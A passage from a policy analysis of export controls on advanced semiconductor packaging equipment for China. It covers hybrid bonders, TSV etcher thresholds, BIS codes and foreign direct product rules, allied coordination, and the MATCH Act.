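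These are real achievements, but they are weaker evidence against a control on Besi's machines than they look. Xtacking joins whole wafers, and the Jasminer X4 appears to have used the same approach, so neither product shows that a Chinese company can place individual dies with the accuracy and cleanliness that AMD's processors require. They also don't show that China can make the machines, since a chipmaker can learn to use an imported bonder well without being able to build one.

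The Jasminer X4 matters more as a possible way around the control. If a designer can bond a wafer of memory directly to a wafer of processors, the chip gets very high bandwidth without HBM or a die-to-wafer bonder. The main limitation is memory capacity. A mining chip needs only a few gigabytes, but a large language model can fill more than a hundred. Adding layers by wafer-to-wafer bonding brings back the problem of faulty dies. The approach could suit smaller models or memory that works alongside HBM. Blocking it would also require a control on wafer-to-wafer bonders, which come from Austria and Japan and serve the much larger markets for image sensors and flash.

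Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, are also entering the field. In October 2026 Hsiao reported that China's largest equipment makers were doing so through acquisitions. An acquisition can bring in engineers and designs quickly, but the machines must still go through a long qualification process.

The Chinese government evidently thinks some of the country's bonding technology is worth protecting. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. The restricted category includes design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips and for 3D flash memory, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Companies could still export this technology with a licence, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

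According to *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), China's draft export rule would require a licence for a memory chip design if it used wafer bonding, transferred data at 1.5 gigabits per second or more, or stored at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. The draft covers know-how and intellectual property but not finished chips. It could affect reported deals in which Samsung and SK Hynix would license YMTC's patents, according to *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung* (Downing, 2026).

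If two of the world's largest memory makers want those patents, China leads in at least one use of wafer-to-wafer bonding. That makes the technology a poor target for Western controls and gives Beijing something to withhold in return. This matters little for die-to-wafer machines, because the draft concerns designs for memory and AI chips, which Besi doesn't sell.

The hardest part is deciding when to impose a control. Hybrid bonding is not yet necessary for HBM, so a control would have little effect now, but waiting until it is necessary would let Chinese firms buy the machines first. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT had probably acquired enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, despite export controls.

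A stockpile of hybrid bonders would not have to be large. AI Frontiers' best guess for Chinese HBM production in 2026 works out at about 7 million stacks. If each stack had 16 memory dies, that output would take 112 million placements. A machine that finishes one wafer an hour, with 500 dies on each, would make about 3.5 million placements in 7,000 working hours. China would then need:

112 million / 3.5 million = 32 machines

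Downtime and failed bonds would raise the number of machines needed, perhaps to 50 or 100. The machines should be fairly easy to track because there would be so few and each would need support from its maker. But even a small number exported before a control took effect could supply much of the Chinese industry.

This favours acting early, if governments act at all. The drawback is that Chinese toolmakers would gain a protected market well before the control did any good. If HBM makers do not adopt hybrid bonding until 2029 or later, Naura and its Chinese competitors have at least two years to produce a usable die-to-wafer bonder. That may not be enough, since Hanwha Semitech delivered its first hybrid bonder in 2022 and was still trying to get its second through customer evaluations four years later.

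## Writing a rule that catches advanced packaging and nothing else

A government that decides to control a step such as hybrid bonding must still describe the machines used for it. Exporters classify a tool before selling it, mostly from its specifications, and cannot know what the buyer will be packaging in three years. The rule therefore needs a property that can be measured on the machine, as Wassenaar's criterion of clear and objective specification also requires.

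Most packaging tools can make more than one product. A bonding machine that attaches AI processors to interposers could attach phone processors with a different program, and a lithography machine that prints interposer wiring can also print wiring for a camera sensor's package. A rule can therefore catch tools used for ordinary products or miss tools used for AI packages, and changing it to fix one error usually makes the other worse.

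### Two etchers controlled for all of China

According to CSIS, the United States extended its country-wide controls to advanced packaging equipment in December 2024. In the text BIS published, this equipment is two kinds of machine for etching through-silicon vias (TSVs). Both fall under code 3B001 on the US control list, and exporters need a licence to sell them to any buyer in China.

One kind cuts the holes for the vias. A machine needs a licence only if it meets all three of these criteria:

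- It etches silicon at more than 7 µm per minute.
- The depth of its holes varies by no more than 2% across the wafer.
- It makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

The other kind etches the back of a thinned wafer until the buried vias show. BIS defined it by four features rather than numerical limits, and a machine must have all four to be controlled. They are at least two independent radio-frequency power sources, at least two independent gas sources, a means of correcting for uneven grinding, and a sensor that detects when the vias appear.

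The 10:1 ratio is meant to spare tools for older chips. BIS believed the vias in advanced packaging fit this ratio but those in "legacy processes" did not. In older camera-sensor packages, for instance, the holes are often only two or three times as deep as they are wide. BIS added the limits on speed and evenness because mass production depends on both. A Chinese sensor maker that needs a controlled etcher can apply for a license, and officials will consider the application case by case unless another restriction covers the buyer or the use.

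The 10:1 threshold is very close to the depth-to-width ratio that AI packages need. A via 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep meets it exactly, but one 12 µm wide and 110 µm deep has a ratio of 9.2:1, so a machine that could not exceed that ratio would escape the rule. The wider via takes up 44% more area, which hardly matters in an interposer. If the vias have the same 130 µm pitch as the larger bumps beneath them, each 12 µm via occupies less than 1% of the space available to it.

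Toolmakers can also easily design machines to stay just under the speed limit. A machine that etches 6.9 µm per minute needs no licence under this entry, however deep and even its holes are. It would cut a hole 100 µm deep in 14.5 minutes, compared with 14.3 minutes at the limit. A manufacturer restricted to machines that etch 5 µm per minute would need 40% more of them for the same output, which would be expensive but possible.

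BIS also did not specify what size of hole to use when measuring etching speed. Etching slows as a hole gets deeper and narrower, so the same machine could exceed 7 µm per minute in a wide, shallow hole but not in a narrow, deep one.

Neither TSV entry has a wafer-size limit, which might have been a useful fourth criterion. Silicon interposers for AI chips are made on 300-millimetre wafers, while many motion sensors are made on 200-millimetre ones. BIS limits several of its other entries to tools for 300-millimetre wafers. A definition from a different US rule, eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* (2026), treats silicon wafers of 200 millimetres or less as legacy technology.

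### Tools controlled only for some buyers

In December 2024 BIS created two more codes, 3B993 and 3B994, for tools that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. Exporters need a licence to sell these tools to "Footnote 5" companies, which are Entity List companies that BIS links to advanced chip production. Other Chinese buyers can generally get the tools without a licence, unless they plan a use that US rules restrict.

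For example, 3B001 and 3B993 both cover DUV lithography machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, and overlay error determines which one applies. A machine with an error of 1.5 nm or less falls under 3B001 and needs a licence for export to anywhere in China, while one with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm falls under 3B993.

| Code | Examples | When a sale to China needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
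| 3B001 (part) | TSV etchers; the most precise DUV machines | Any buyer |
| 3D992 | Design software for packages with several dies | Any buyer |
| 3B993 | Less precise DUV machines; some etching, cleaning and inspection tools | Footnote 5 companies; restricted uses |
| 3B994 | Some ion implanters; tools that measure 3D transistors | Footnote 5 companies; restricted uses |
| 3B991 | Die bonders; equipment for processing very thin wafers | Listed companies; restricted uses |

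Packaging tools would fit naturally into 3B993 or 3B994, since nearly all of them have ordinary uses, but neither code lists them by name. One entry, for dry etchers that switch gases quickly, might cover some TSV machines, because the Bosch process alternates between gases. Packaging lithography is far too coarse to fall under either code. ASML's XT:260, for example, has a resolution limit of 260 nm, nearly six times the size that would bring it under either one.

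Several packaging tools instead fall under 3B991, an older code with much weaker controls. It covers equipment for working on the backs of wafers thinner than 100 µm, and die bonders that place dies to within 10 µm when assembling "hybrid integrated circuits". That term refers to packages that combine several components and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. BIS controls these tools only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters need a licence to ship them to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, but not to an ordinary buyer in China.

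The code has a much stronger effect on Chinese toolmakers. Exporters need a licence to send any item on the US control list to China if it will help to develop or produce equipment described in 3B991. BIS removed a qualification that distinguished front-end from back-end equipment, partly to stop companies from obtaining parts for packaging tools and using them in fabrication tools. An American company may therefore need a licence to sell a listed component to a Chinese firm developing a precise die bonder, even though it could sell a finished bonder to a Chinese packaging plant without a licence.

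Even specialists find overlapping rules like these hard to follow. *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, a guide for exporters from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says "We all wish that BIS would simplify this mess!" BIS acknowledged that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

### Design software

The December rule also introduced a country-wide control on software for designing advanced packages, which Alston & Bird (2024) listed among the main changes. The control covers software designed for combining several dies in one component, if it can plan where the dies go and can design or simulate the dies and the package together.

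BIS did much less here to exclude ordinary products. Its explanation of the rule refers to complex 3D layouts and advanced simulations of interference, but the legal text requires neither and sets no minimum number of connections or level of performance. A designer combining two dies for a smartwatch could need software with the same functions as someone designing an AI accelerator. But a program with only one of the two functions falls outside the definition, so a vendor might try to sell the functions as separate programs.

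Software is easier to cut off after a sale than machinery, because customers often need new licence keys to keep using it, while an etcher can keep running for years. BIS treats a key like the software it unlocks, even if the customer obtained the software lawfully before a control took effect.

Vendors still have to know who their customers are. In July 2025 Cadence, one of the two main American suppliers, admitted to 61 violations of US export rules. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the company had reason to know that one customer was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Its combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

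### Changes since December 2024

BIS amended and clarified the December rule in January 2025. Miller & Chevalier's review, which runs to July 2026, mentions no new controls on packaging tools. The main changes in 2026 concerned chips. BIS relaxed its policy on H200 exports in January, and in April it extended a deadline to the end of the year for chip designers seeking approved status (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

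The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on subsystems of chipmaking machines, and BIS intended to implement the plan's export provisions by the end of September 2026. A rule on subsystems could also affect Chinese makers of packaging tools, depending on how it defined a subsystem.

### A limit on connection pitch

A broader packaging control could be based on pitch, since dense connections distinguish advanced packaging. A rule might cover any machine designed to join dies at a pitch of 10 µm or less. It would catch the wafer bonders that make phone camera sensors, whose connections are a few micrometres apart, but miss the equipment used to package Nvidia's H200, which has solder bumps at several times the 10 µm limit.

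Raising the limit to 60 µm would cover the H200, but also many more ordinary products. The chips that drive phone and television screens, for example, often have contacts only about 25 µm apart.

Pitch is also more a property of the dies than of the machine, because designers set the spacing of the bumps and a bonder only has to line them up. If the tolerance is one fortieth of the pitch, joining dies at a 10 µm pitch requires an accuracy of 250 nm. A supplier could advertise a bonder accurate to 300 nm as designed for a 12 µm pitch and sell it without a licence. Recalibrating it later to cut its error by a sixth would make it accurate enough for 10 µm.

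BIS has already had trouble with a similar limit for memory chips. Its definition of advanced DRAM used to depend on half-pitch, a measure of how closely a chip's features are spaced. Manufacturers could fit in much more memory without crossing the limit by redesigning the cells or stacking them. In December 2024 BIS replaced half-pitch with limits on cell area and memory density, which are closer to what it wanted to restrict.

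### A limit on placement accuracy

Accuracy is a better criterion because it describes the machine. But a rule covering every bonder that can place a die to within 1 µm would also catch machines that assemble laser modules for telephone and internet networks, since a laser has to line up precisely with the optical parts that carry its light. The rule could still miss bonders used for some AI packages. TSMC's microbumps have pitches of up to 60 µm, and if placement must be accurate to one fortieth of the pitch, a 60 µm pitch requires an accuracy of only 1.5 µm.

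A 200 nm accuracy limit for placing individual dies would be much more selective. It would cover the die-to-wafer hybrid bonders that Besi sells while leaving out ordinary die bonders and the wafer-to-wafer machines used for camera sensors. It would also affect some ordinary products, such as AMD's desktop processors with 3D V-Cache. But it would miss the H200 and all the HBM in production in 2026, because both use solder. A limit can therefore single out hybrid bonding quite well, but not advanced packaging as a whole.

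Suppliers could also design machines around an accuracy limit. A bonder's error comes partly from the cameras that find the alignment marks and partly from the mechanism that moves the die. If the two are independent, they combine like this:

total error = √(camera error² + motion error²)

A bonder with a camera error of 0.9 µm and a motion error of 0.6 µm has a total error of about 1.1 µm, so a 1 µm rule would not cover it. A camera with an error of 0.5 µm would reduce the total to about 0.8 µm. The supplier could sell the bonder first and the better camera a year later.

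A rule based on accuracy also depends on how suppliers measure it. Bonders are often more accurate when they work slowly, so a supplier could avoid the rule by reporting the error measured at full speed, then let customers slow the machine down for difficult products. A workable rule would have to specify the speed, the size of the test die and the share of placements that must fall within the limit.

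### How far the rules can stop later upgrades

US rules do cover some upgrades. The code for TSV etchers includes components and accessories specially designed for them, so a new sensor made for a controlled etcher could need a licence. But a camera or sensor that also fits ordinary machines may not count as specially designed.

BIS went further for DUV lithography, where it controls hardware, software and know-how designed to raise the output of certain machines by more than 1%. A similar clause for packaging could cover anything designed to bring a bonder or TSV etcher across the limit, even if it also fitted other machines. The December rule has no such clause for TSV etchers.

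Some machines have built-in functions that need only a software key to unlock. BIS said its policies on these keys varied by product category, and it left them unchanged but asked for comments. A bonder could therefore arrive with its most accurate mode locked, and policies outside the rule would determine how the key was treated.

The maker's own engineers would have to be careful about helping with an upgrade. BIS tells exporters to treat a customer's request for service as a warning sign if someone else has altered the machine for a more advanced, restricted use. This gives a government some influence over complex machines that need their makers' support. It does little to stop a Chinese firm that can modify and maintain a simpler machine itself.

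### A limit on intended use

A government could require a licence for any tool intended for packaging AI chips, instead of setting technical limits, but it would then have to define an AI chip. If it defined one as a processor packaged with HBM, the rule would also cover some internet router chips, which use HBM to store traffic briefly. But it would not cover a Chinese AI chip that gets its memory bandwidth from a wafer of ordinary DRAM bonded directly to the processor wafer.

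The harder problem is that a plant can change its products without changing its tools. A packaging company might buy 20 bonders for phone processors, describe the purchase truthfully, and move half of them to AI accelerators two years later. The company might need new programs and new fixtures to hold the dies, but nothing from the original supplier. A sale just below the rule's limit would therefore involve the same machine as a controlled sale, and only the customer's plans would differ.

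In January 2025, BIS argued that chip controls would work better with "verifiable technical metrics" than with customers' claims about performance. A foundry knows which process it used to make a die and can check the transistor count with the packaging company. The seller of a bonder has no comparable way to confirm what its customer will package.

### Fabrication tools have ordinary uses too

Dual use alone doesn't rule out packaging controls. Governments control DUV machines even though they can print chips for washing machines as well as AI processors for Huawei. BIS moved seven kinds of fabrication equipment from 3B001 to 3B993 because chipmakers also used them for older chips. It still controlled the equipment, but required licences for a narrower set of buyers. It could control die bonders and wafer grinders in the same way.

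Such controls put more work on exporters and officials. In December 2024 BIS created a licence exception that lets a fab on the Entity List buy certain equipment as long as it doesn't make advanced chips. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, report when chipmaking equipment is installed and confirm every year that the fab isn't using it for advanced chips. BIS expected this to produce 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations:

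306 + 306 + 102 = 714 filings

Only one company was eligible at the time. If each of the 134 packaging plants China had in 2021 required even a tenth as much paperwork, the total would be nearly 10,000 filings. Many of these plants do no advanced packaging, but officials would first have to find out which ones do.

Recent cases show how much there is to check. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment they had sold without a license. After a customer was added to the Entity List, they had moved assembly and testing to South Korea and wrongly treated the machines as foreign-made. A month earlier, according to Crowell & Moring, the German engineering company Exyte received a $1.5 million penalty because its Shanghai affiliate illegally caused the transfer of about $2.8 million in goods.

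Investigators also have to follow machines after delivery. Payne and Sivakumar write in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that BIS increasingly looks at servicing, software support and assembly abroad as well as the original export. The agency received $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year. It asked for another $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement team and add specialised engineers. Those people would have to cover all the goods BIS controls, of which packaging tools are only a small part.

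Buyer-based controls are even harder to apply when they depend on who owns the buyer. In September 2025 BIS announced that Entity List restrictions would also cover companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the rule during trade talks with China. As of July 2026, the rule was due to take effect on 10 November unless BIS delayed it again. Under the rule, a toolmaker would need to know who owned a packaging company as well as whether the company itself was listed.

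Packaging would probably be harder to police than fabrication. BIS warns exporters to be suspicious when a fab that makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones. A similar warning would rarely help with a die bonder or a grinder, because a plant that packages phone chips has a legitimate reason to order one. Many packaging tools are also easier to resell than a lithography machine.

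Controls would be much easier to enforce on some tools than on others. BIS could realistically track the 50 or 100 hybrid bonders that China's HBM output might require. Dicing saws and moulding presses are spread across far more plants and used for almost every kind of chip, so tracking them would take much more work for each AI package it prevented.

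## What one, two or several governments can cut off

Even a well-worded export control affects only the sellers that the government imposing it can reach. The United States can block sales by American toolmakers by itself. To block sales by Besi or Disco, it needs help from the Dutch or Japanese government, or has to extend its own law to their machines. A control is unilateral if one government imposes it, bilateral if two do, and plurilateral if several agree on it outside a formal regime.

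### Adding countries one at a time

The table shows how much of the world's supply of a hypothetical packaging tool Chinese buyers would lose as more governments banned sales to them. The supply shares are illustrative: Japan 25%, the Netherlands 20%, China 12%, the United States, South Korea and Singapore 10% each, Taiwan and Germany 4% each, Israel 3% and Austria 2%.

The lithography shares are actual figures for 2024, when the Netherlands had 79% of the whole market and Japan had 17%. The ranges in the table allow for the other 4%, which could come from any country, including China.

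| Governments taking part | Dispersed packaging tool (illustrative) | All lithography (2024) | EUV lithography |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 10% | 0–4% | 0% |
| + Netherlands | 30% | 79–83% | 100% |
| + Japan | 55% | 96–100% | 100% |
| + South Korea | 65% | 96–100% | 100% |
| + Singapore | 75% | 96–100% | 100% |
| + Taiwan | 79% | 96–100% | 100% |
| + Israel | 82% | 96–100% | 100% |
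| + Germany | 86% | 96–100% | 100% |
| + Austria | 88% | 96–100% | 100% |

The US and Dutch governments can cut off the supply of EUV machines between them. According to CSIS, the US government persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel the licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC. With Japan, they can cut off almost all other lithography machines too, and the US brought both Japan and the Netherlands into its wider controls in 2023.

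Even if nine governments restricted the packaging tool, China would still have access to 12% of the supply. No coalition can reduce that share by restricting its own machines, because its members cannot stop a Chinese toolmaker from selling to a Chinese plant. The most they can do is withhold parts, which makes the Chinese machines harder to build.

Losing most of the world's supply does not necessarily cause a shortage either. Suppose Chinese plants normally buy 30% of all the tools sold, which is again an illustrative figure. They run short only when the supply still open to them falls below that:

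shortage = China's normal purchases − supply still open to China

If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan take part, 45% of world supply remains open to China, which normally buys 30%. Korean and Singaporean makers can sell more to China while their former customers buy from American, Dutch and Japanese firms instead. Adding South Korea leaves 35%, which is still enough. China first falls short when Singapore also joins, but by only 5 percentage points, or a sixth of what it normally buys. With all nine governments, the shortage is 18 points, or 60% of normal purchases. If Chinese toolmakers then doubled their output, the shortage would fall to 6 points, or 20%.

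This is a long-run calculation. In practice, shortages would appear sooner, because factories cannot switch suppliers immediately and the remaining machines may not do the same work.

Suppliers of real packaging tools are often less evenly spread across countries than in the hypothetical case. The Dutch government could cut off every die-to-wafer hybrid bonder in volume production in late 2026, and the Japanese government could cut off most wafer grinders and saws. For the fabrication-type tools used in packaging, the United States had 65% of the market in 2024 and Japan had 15%. If both cut China off, it would be left with the remaining 20%, about a third of which is Chinese-made.

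One or two governments may therefore be enough to control a single packaging step. Controlling packaging broadly takes many more, because different steps depend on different countries. Each government would have to restrict some of its own firms to hinder a packaging line that mostly uses other countries' machines.

### When another country's firm takes the sale

Trade officials use the term "backfill" for when one government stops its firms from selling and a foreign competitor fills the order. CSIS names South Korea as a significant backfill concern for some deposition tools. It also quotes Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, saying she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe.

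Backfill can leave the controlling country worse off than having no control. Suppose an American firm sells 50 bonders a year to China for $2 million each and spends 15% of its revenue on research. A unilateral control costs it $100 million a year in sales and, if it keeps to that ratio, $15 million in research. If a Singaporean rival takes the orders and spends the same share on research, its research budget grows by $15 million. The Chinese plants still get 50 bonders a year, and the American firm faces a stronger competitor in its other markets.

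The accounts of the largest toolmakers showed no such losses in the first years of the chip controls. CSIS found that the top three American firms' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). CSIS considers the most likely explanation to be that Chinese buyers were stockpiling ahead of further controls. If so, some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and the deposition toolmaker ASM told investors to expect lower Chinese purchases.

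Whitney and colleagues worry about a more lasting loss. Once Chinese buyers see American supplies as unreliable, they rebuild their production lines around other firms' machines and parts, and they might not come back even if Washington later lifted the control.

In 2019, before any significant US export controls applied to it, the flash-memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. The campaign occupied more than 800 people full time at YMTC and its suppliers. This supports Whitney and colleagues' account of how buyers behave, but it suggests that exempting packaging tools from controls would not fully reassure buyers who have watched controls spread through the rest of the industry.

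Gregory Allen, whose CSIS study describes the YMTC campaign, replies that China wanted to replace foreign equipment anyway. A 2006 government plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for toolmakers, such as supplying half of the equipment for 90–32 nanometre processes by 2020 and producing EUV machines by 2030. China also came to dominate the production of machines that make solar cells, which the United States never restricted.

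Allen accepts that controls made Chinese officials and companies keener on domestic tools. But he argues that this did not necessarily make Chinese toolmakers more capable, since later controls also cut them off from foreign parts and advice. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

This reply is weaker for packaging than for fabrication. Chinese packaging plants have mostly been free to buy foreign machines, and China's share of conventional packaging tools fell after 2019 despite the national policy of self-reliance. A control might therefore create demand for Chinese tools that the policy did not create.

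### One chip inside the machine

The calculations of what each coalition could cut off assume that a government can restrict only firms based in its own country. The United States claims the power to restrict many firms based elsewhere, which is the main objection to the argument that packaging suppliers are too dispersed to control.

In December 2024 BIS added two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools. Under both, a foreign machine on the relevant list can fall under US law just because it contains a chip made with American equipment, or with foreign equipment based on American technology. Making a chip includes packaging and testing it, so an American machine in the plant that packaged the chip can be enough to bring the foreign machine under US law.

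BIS found such equipment so common in chip plants that it presumes every chip qualifies. If a machine fits one of the listed descriptions and contains at least one chip, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. A modern bonder needs chips to run its cameras and motors, so almost any bonder would qualify. For listed tools that contain an American chip, BIS also removed the usual 25% threshold for American content if the tools are going to destinations or companies that the new rules cover.

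CSIS points out that this reasoning could conceivably cover any company's chipmaking equipment. Even a Chinese tool built entirely with Chinese chips would have qualified in 2024, because China still used some American machines to make its chips. On this view, American jurisdiction depends little on America's market share.

One of the two rules covers sales to any buyer in China, but only of the machines that BIS considers most important for advanced chips. The other covers a much longer list of machines, but only when the deal involves a Footnote 5 company, which is a company that BIS links to advanced chip production.

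BIS then exempted a list of 33 countries from most of this, including Japan, Australia, Britain and most of the European Union (the Netherlands, Germany and Austria among them). South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel are not on the list. A country that is not listed can still avoid the country-wide rule by adopting equivalent controls, which means adding the same item to its own control list and reviewing licence applications in the same way.

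### Which packaging tools the rules cover

The missing countries matter most in packaging. Singapore is home to ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa, South Korea to Hanmi and Hanwha Semitech, and Israel to Camtek.

The country-wide rule covers the etching section of 3B001, which includes the two kinds of TSV etcher that BIS controls. The Footnote 5 rule covers most of 3B991, the older code that includes die bonders and equipment for very thin wafers. Neither rule applies to a tool outside the listed codes, however many chips it contains.

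Whether a foreign seller needs an American licence then depends on where it ships from and, in many cases, where its parent company has its headquarters:

| Sale | US licence needed under the 2024 rules? |
|---|---|
| Controlled TSV etcher, South Korean firm, to any Chinese buyer | Yes, unless South Korea adopts equivalent controls |
| Controlled TSV etcher, Japanese firm shipping from Japan, to any Chinese buyer | No |
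| Controlled TSV etcher, Japanese firm shipping from Malaysia, to any Chinese buyer | Yes |
| 3B991 die bonder, Singaporean firm shipping from Singapore, to a Footnote 5 company | Yes |
| 3B991 die bonder, South Korean firm shipping from South Korea, to a Footnote 5 company | No |
| 3B991 die bonder, Dutch firm shipping from the Netherlands or Malaysia, to a Footnote 5 company | No |
| 3B991 die bonder, any of these firms, to a Chinese packaging plant not on the Entity List | No |

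The Footnote 5 rule does not require a licence for the South Korean bonder, although CSIS describes the exports of all five missing countries as fully subject to the new rules. BIS treats South Korea as a close partner for licensing purposes, and for such countries the rule requires a licence only for tools under 3B993. Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel are not in that group. A Footnote 5 company that could not get a bonder from ASMPT could therefore ask Hanmi or Besi.

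BIS anticipated this kind of gap. Unless a company's Entity List entry specifies otherwise, officials review a licence application case by case if a foreign machine outside the Footnote 5 licence requirement can do the same job. ASMPT could support its application by citing a comparable Korean or Dutch bonder. Exporters will be able to do this more often when a tool's makers are spread across more countries.

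Applied to the hypothetical packaging tool, the rules help the United States only moderately. If the tool were a 3B991 die bonder, Washington could stop sales to Footnote 5 companies from the United States, Singapore, Taiwan and Israel:

10% + 10% + 4% + 3% = 27%

That is much more than the 10% it controls at home, but 73% of world supply would remain open. If BIS abolished every exemption and all foreign firms complied, the share cut off would rise to 88%, the same as for the nine-government coalition. The objection is right about what US law could do, but the rules as written leave out Dutch and Japanese bonders and do not restrict bonder sales to ordinary Chinese packaging plants.

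### Jurisdiction, enforcement and consent

US export controls have little effect on sellers that can ignore them. Under US rules, a Chinese toolmaker also needs an American licence to sell a 3B991 bonder to a Footnote 5 company in China. But CSIS reports that the US government does not expect Chinese firms in China to comply, and that Huawei openly makes products in defiance of American rules.

Companies in allied countries have more to lose from American penalties, which would threaten their business with American companies and their access to American parts and banks. Hanmi, for example, sells HBM bonders to Micron, and Besi works with Applied Materials. A small toolmaker that sells mainly to China would have less reason to obey. BIS has only a few hundred people to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS, so it relies heavily on exporters to check their own sales.

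The rules also give firms less reason to move production abroad. American equipment firms had expanded their factories abroad, partly to keep supplying China while staying within the letter of US law. After December 2024 there was little doubt that a controlled machine made by an American firm in Malaysia was still subject to US controls. The same applies when a Dutch or Japanese firm ships a tool subject to country-wide controls from a factory outside the exempt countries. Without these rules, makers of packaging tools could more easily avoid the controls by producing in Southeast Asia, which already has many of the factories and suppliers.

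BIS had a legal theory that could have covered Besi, but it left the company to the Dutch government. When it explained the exemptions, it noted that the governments concerned belonged to multilateral control regimes and could control important chipmaking tools themselves. Applying US controls to Besi now would put the company in the middle of a dispute between Washington and The Hague, and the United States would need Dutch help to inspect shipments or stop repairs.

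South Korea's position is less clear. Officials told CSIS that the exemption was meant to encourage South Korea to join the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. But South Korea may prefer to stay out and let American rules restrict its companies, because China would then have less reason to retaliate against it. The lack of a South Korean control therefore does not necessarily mean that the government objects to an American one.

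### What allied governments control now

None of the main allied governments has a country-wide control on packaging tools in general. The Dutch and Japanese lists mainly cover fabrication tools, so they leave out Besi's bonders and Disco's ordinary saws and grinders. But a TSV etcher could fall under one of the Japanese etching entries if it met the technical criteria.

South Korea and Taiwan had not adopted controls equivalent to the American ones by December 2024, according to CSIS, but both protect packaging know-how. South Korea includes the stacking and assembly of advanced memory among its national core technologies, which companies cannot freely transfer abroad. Taiwan's list of core technologies, published in December 2023, includes wafer-level packaging and the special materials and equipment it needs. These rules mainly cover trade secrets and technology transfer, so they restrict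 hiring away a TSMC packaging team more than buying a Taiwanese plating machine.

Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. Taiwanese firms now need permission to sell them strategic high-tech goods, including any packaging equipment that meets the technical definitions. Other Chinese packaging companies remain free to buy the same machines.

### Why Wassenaar cannot easily fill the gap

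A multilateral control through the Wassenaar Arrangement would in principle solve much of the coordination problem, since all the supplier countries in the example except Singapore, Taiwan and Israel belong to it. But the group works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. Russia has little reason to help restrict China's chip industry, especially when its own armed forces depend on imported electronics.

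Members agreed on revised lists in December 2025 even though changes require consensus. Because of that requirement, the entries most likely to pass are those that Russia does not oppose. Each government still decides for itself whether to license exports of a listed item, so two members can control the same bonder while only one refuses a licence.

Governments have started to work around the problem by adding similar entries to their national lists. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls that matched those of countries it called international partners, including one on scanning electron microscopes designed to examine chips. A few governments could control hybrid bonders in the same way without Russia's agreement.

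The drawback of such plurilateral controls is that each government can word and enforce them differently. According to CSIS, the Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023 did not fully align with the American ones. Small differences matter more in packaging because a toolmaker may be able to change a machine's rated accuracy or etching speed just enough to fall outside one country's definition.

### The MATCH Act

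Members of the US Congress have proposed the MATCH Act, which would give allied governments a deadline to adopt controls like the American ones. If they missed it, the US government would have to extend its own controls to exports from their countries. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as primary targets, but the bill could also affect packaging.

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, named TSV deposition and etching tools "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". A toolmaker could not have avoided the controls by keeping its etcher just under 7 µm per minute or a 10:1 aspect ratio. But the same wording would also have covered machines used to make older camera and motion sensors.

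Later that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) dropped the reference to TSV tools and instead covered everything in 3B001 and 3B002 as those codes stood on 1 January 2026. It would still cover the TSV etchers that BIS already controls, but would not automatically cover slower or less capable ones.

| | Bill as introduced | Substitute |
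|---|---|---|
| Packaging tools named | TSV deposition and etching tools | None |
| Existing codes covered | 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless officials exclude an item | 3B001, 3B002 and certain lithography machines from 3B993 |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, or up to 240 with a waiver | 240 days, or up to 300 with a waiver |
| Licence policy for China | Denial | Presumption of denial |

Both versions also contain a general test that could bring in more packaging tools. It covers chipmaking equipment that no "country of concern" produces in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Besi's hybrid bonders would probably have met the test in late 2026, while ordinary moulding presses might not have. Neither text defines "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", so officials would have some freedom to decide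 whether the term includes packaging tools.

Unlike the traditional idea of foreign availability, the test covers only whether China or another country of concern makes a comparable tool. Even ten suppliers in Germany, Singapore and South Korea would not count, because the bill is based on the assumption that Washington can persuade or compel their governments. Of Whitney and colleagues' points about suppliers, only the one about Chinese toolmakers would still count against a control.

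Both versions would also try to hold back Chinese toolmakers by cutting off their access to foreign goods that contain any controlled American content, or even a chip presumed to come from American technology. The introduced bill singled out 15 companies, including four that make or are developing packaging tools: Naura, AMEC, Hwatsing and Kingsemi. Losing these parts could slow work on their next machines, at least until they found Chinese replacements, but it would not remove the machines they had already sold.

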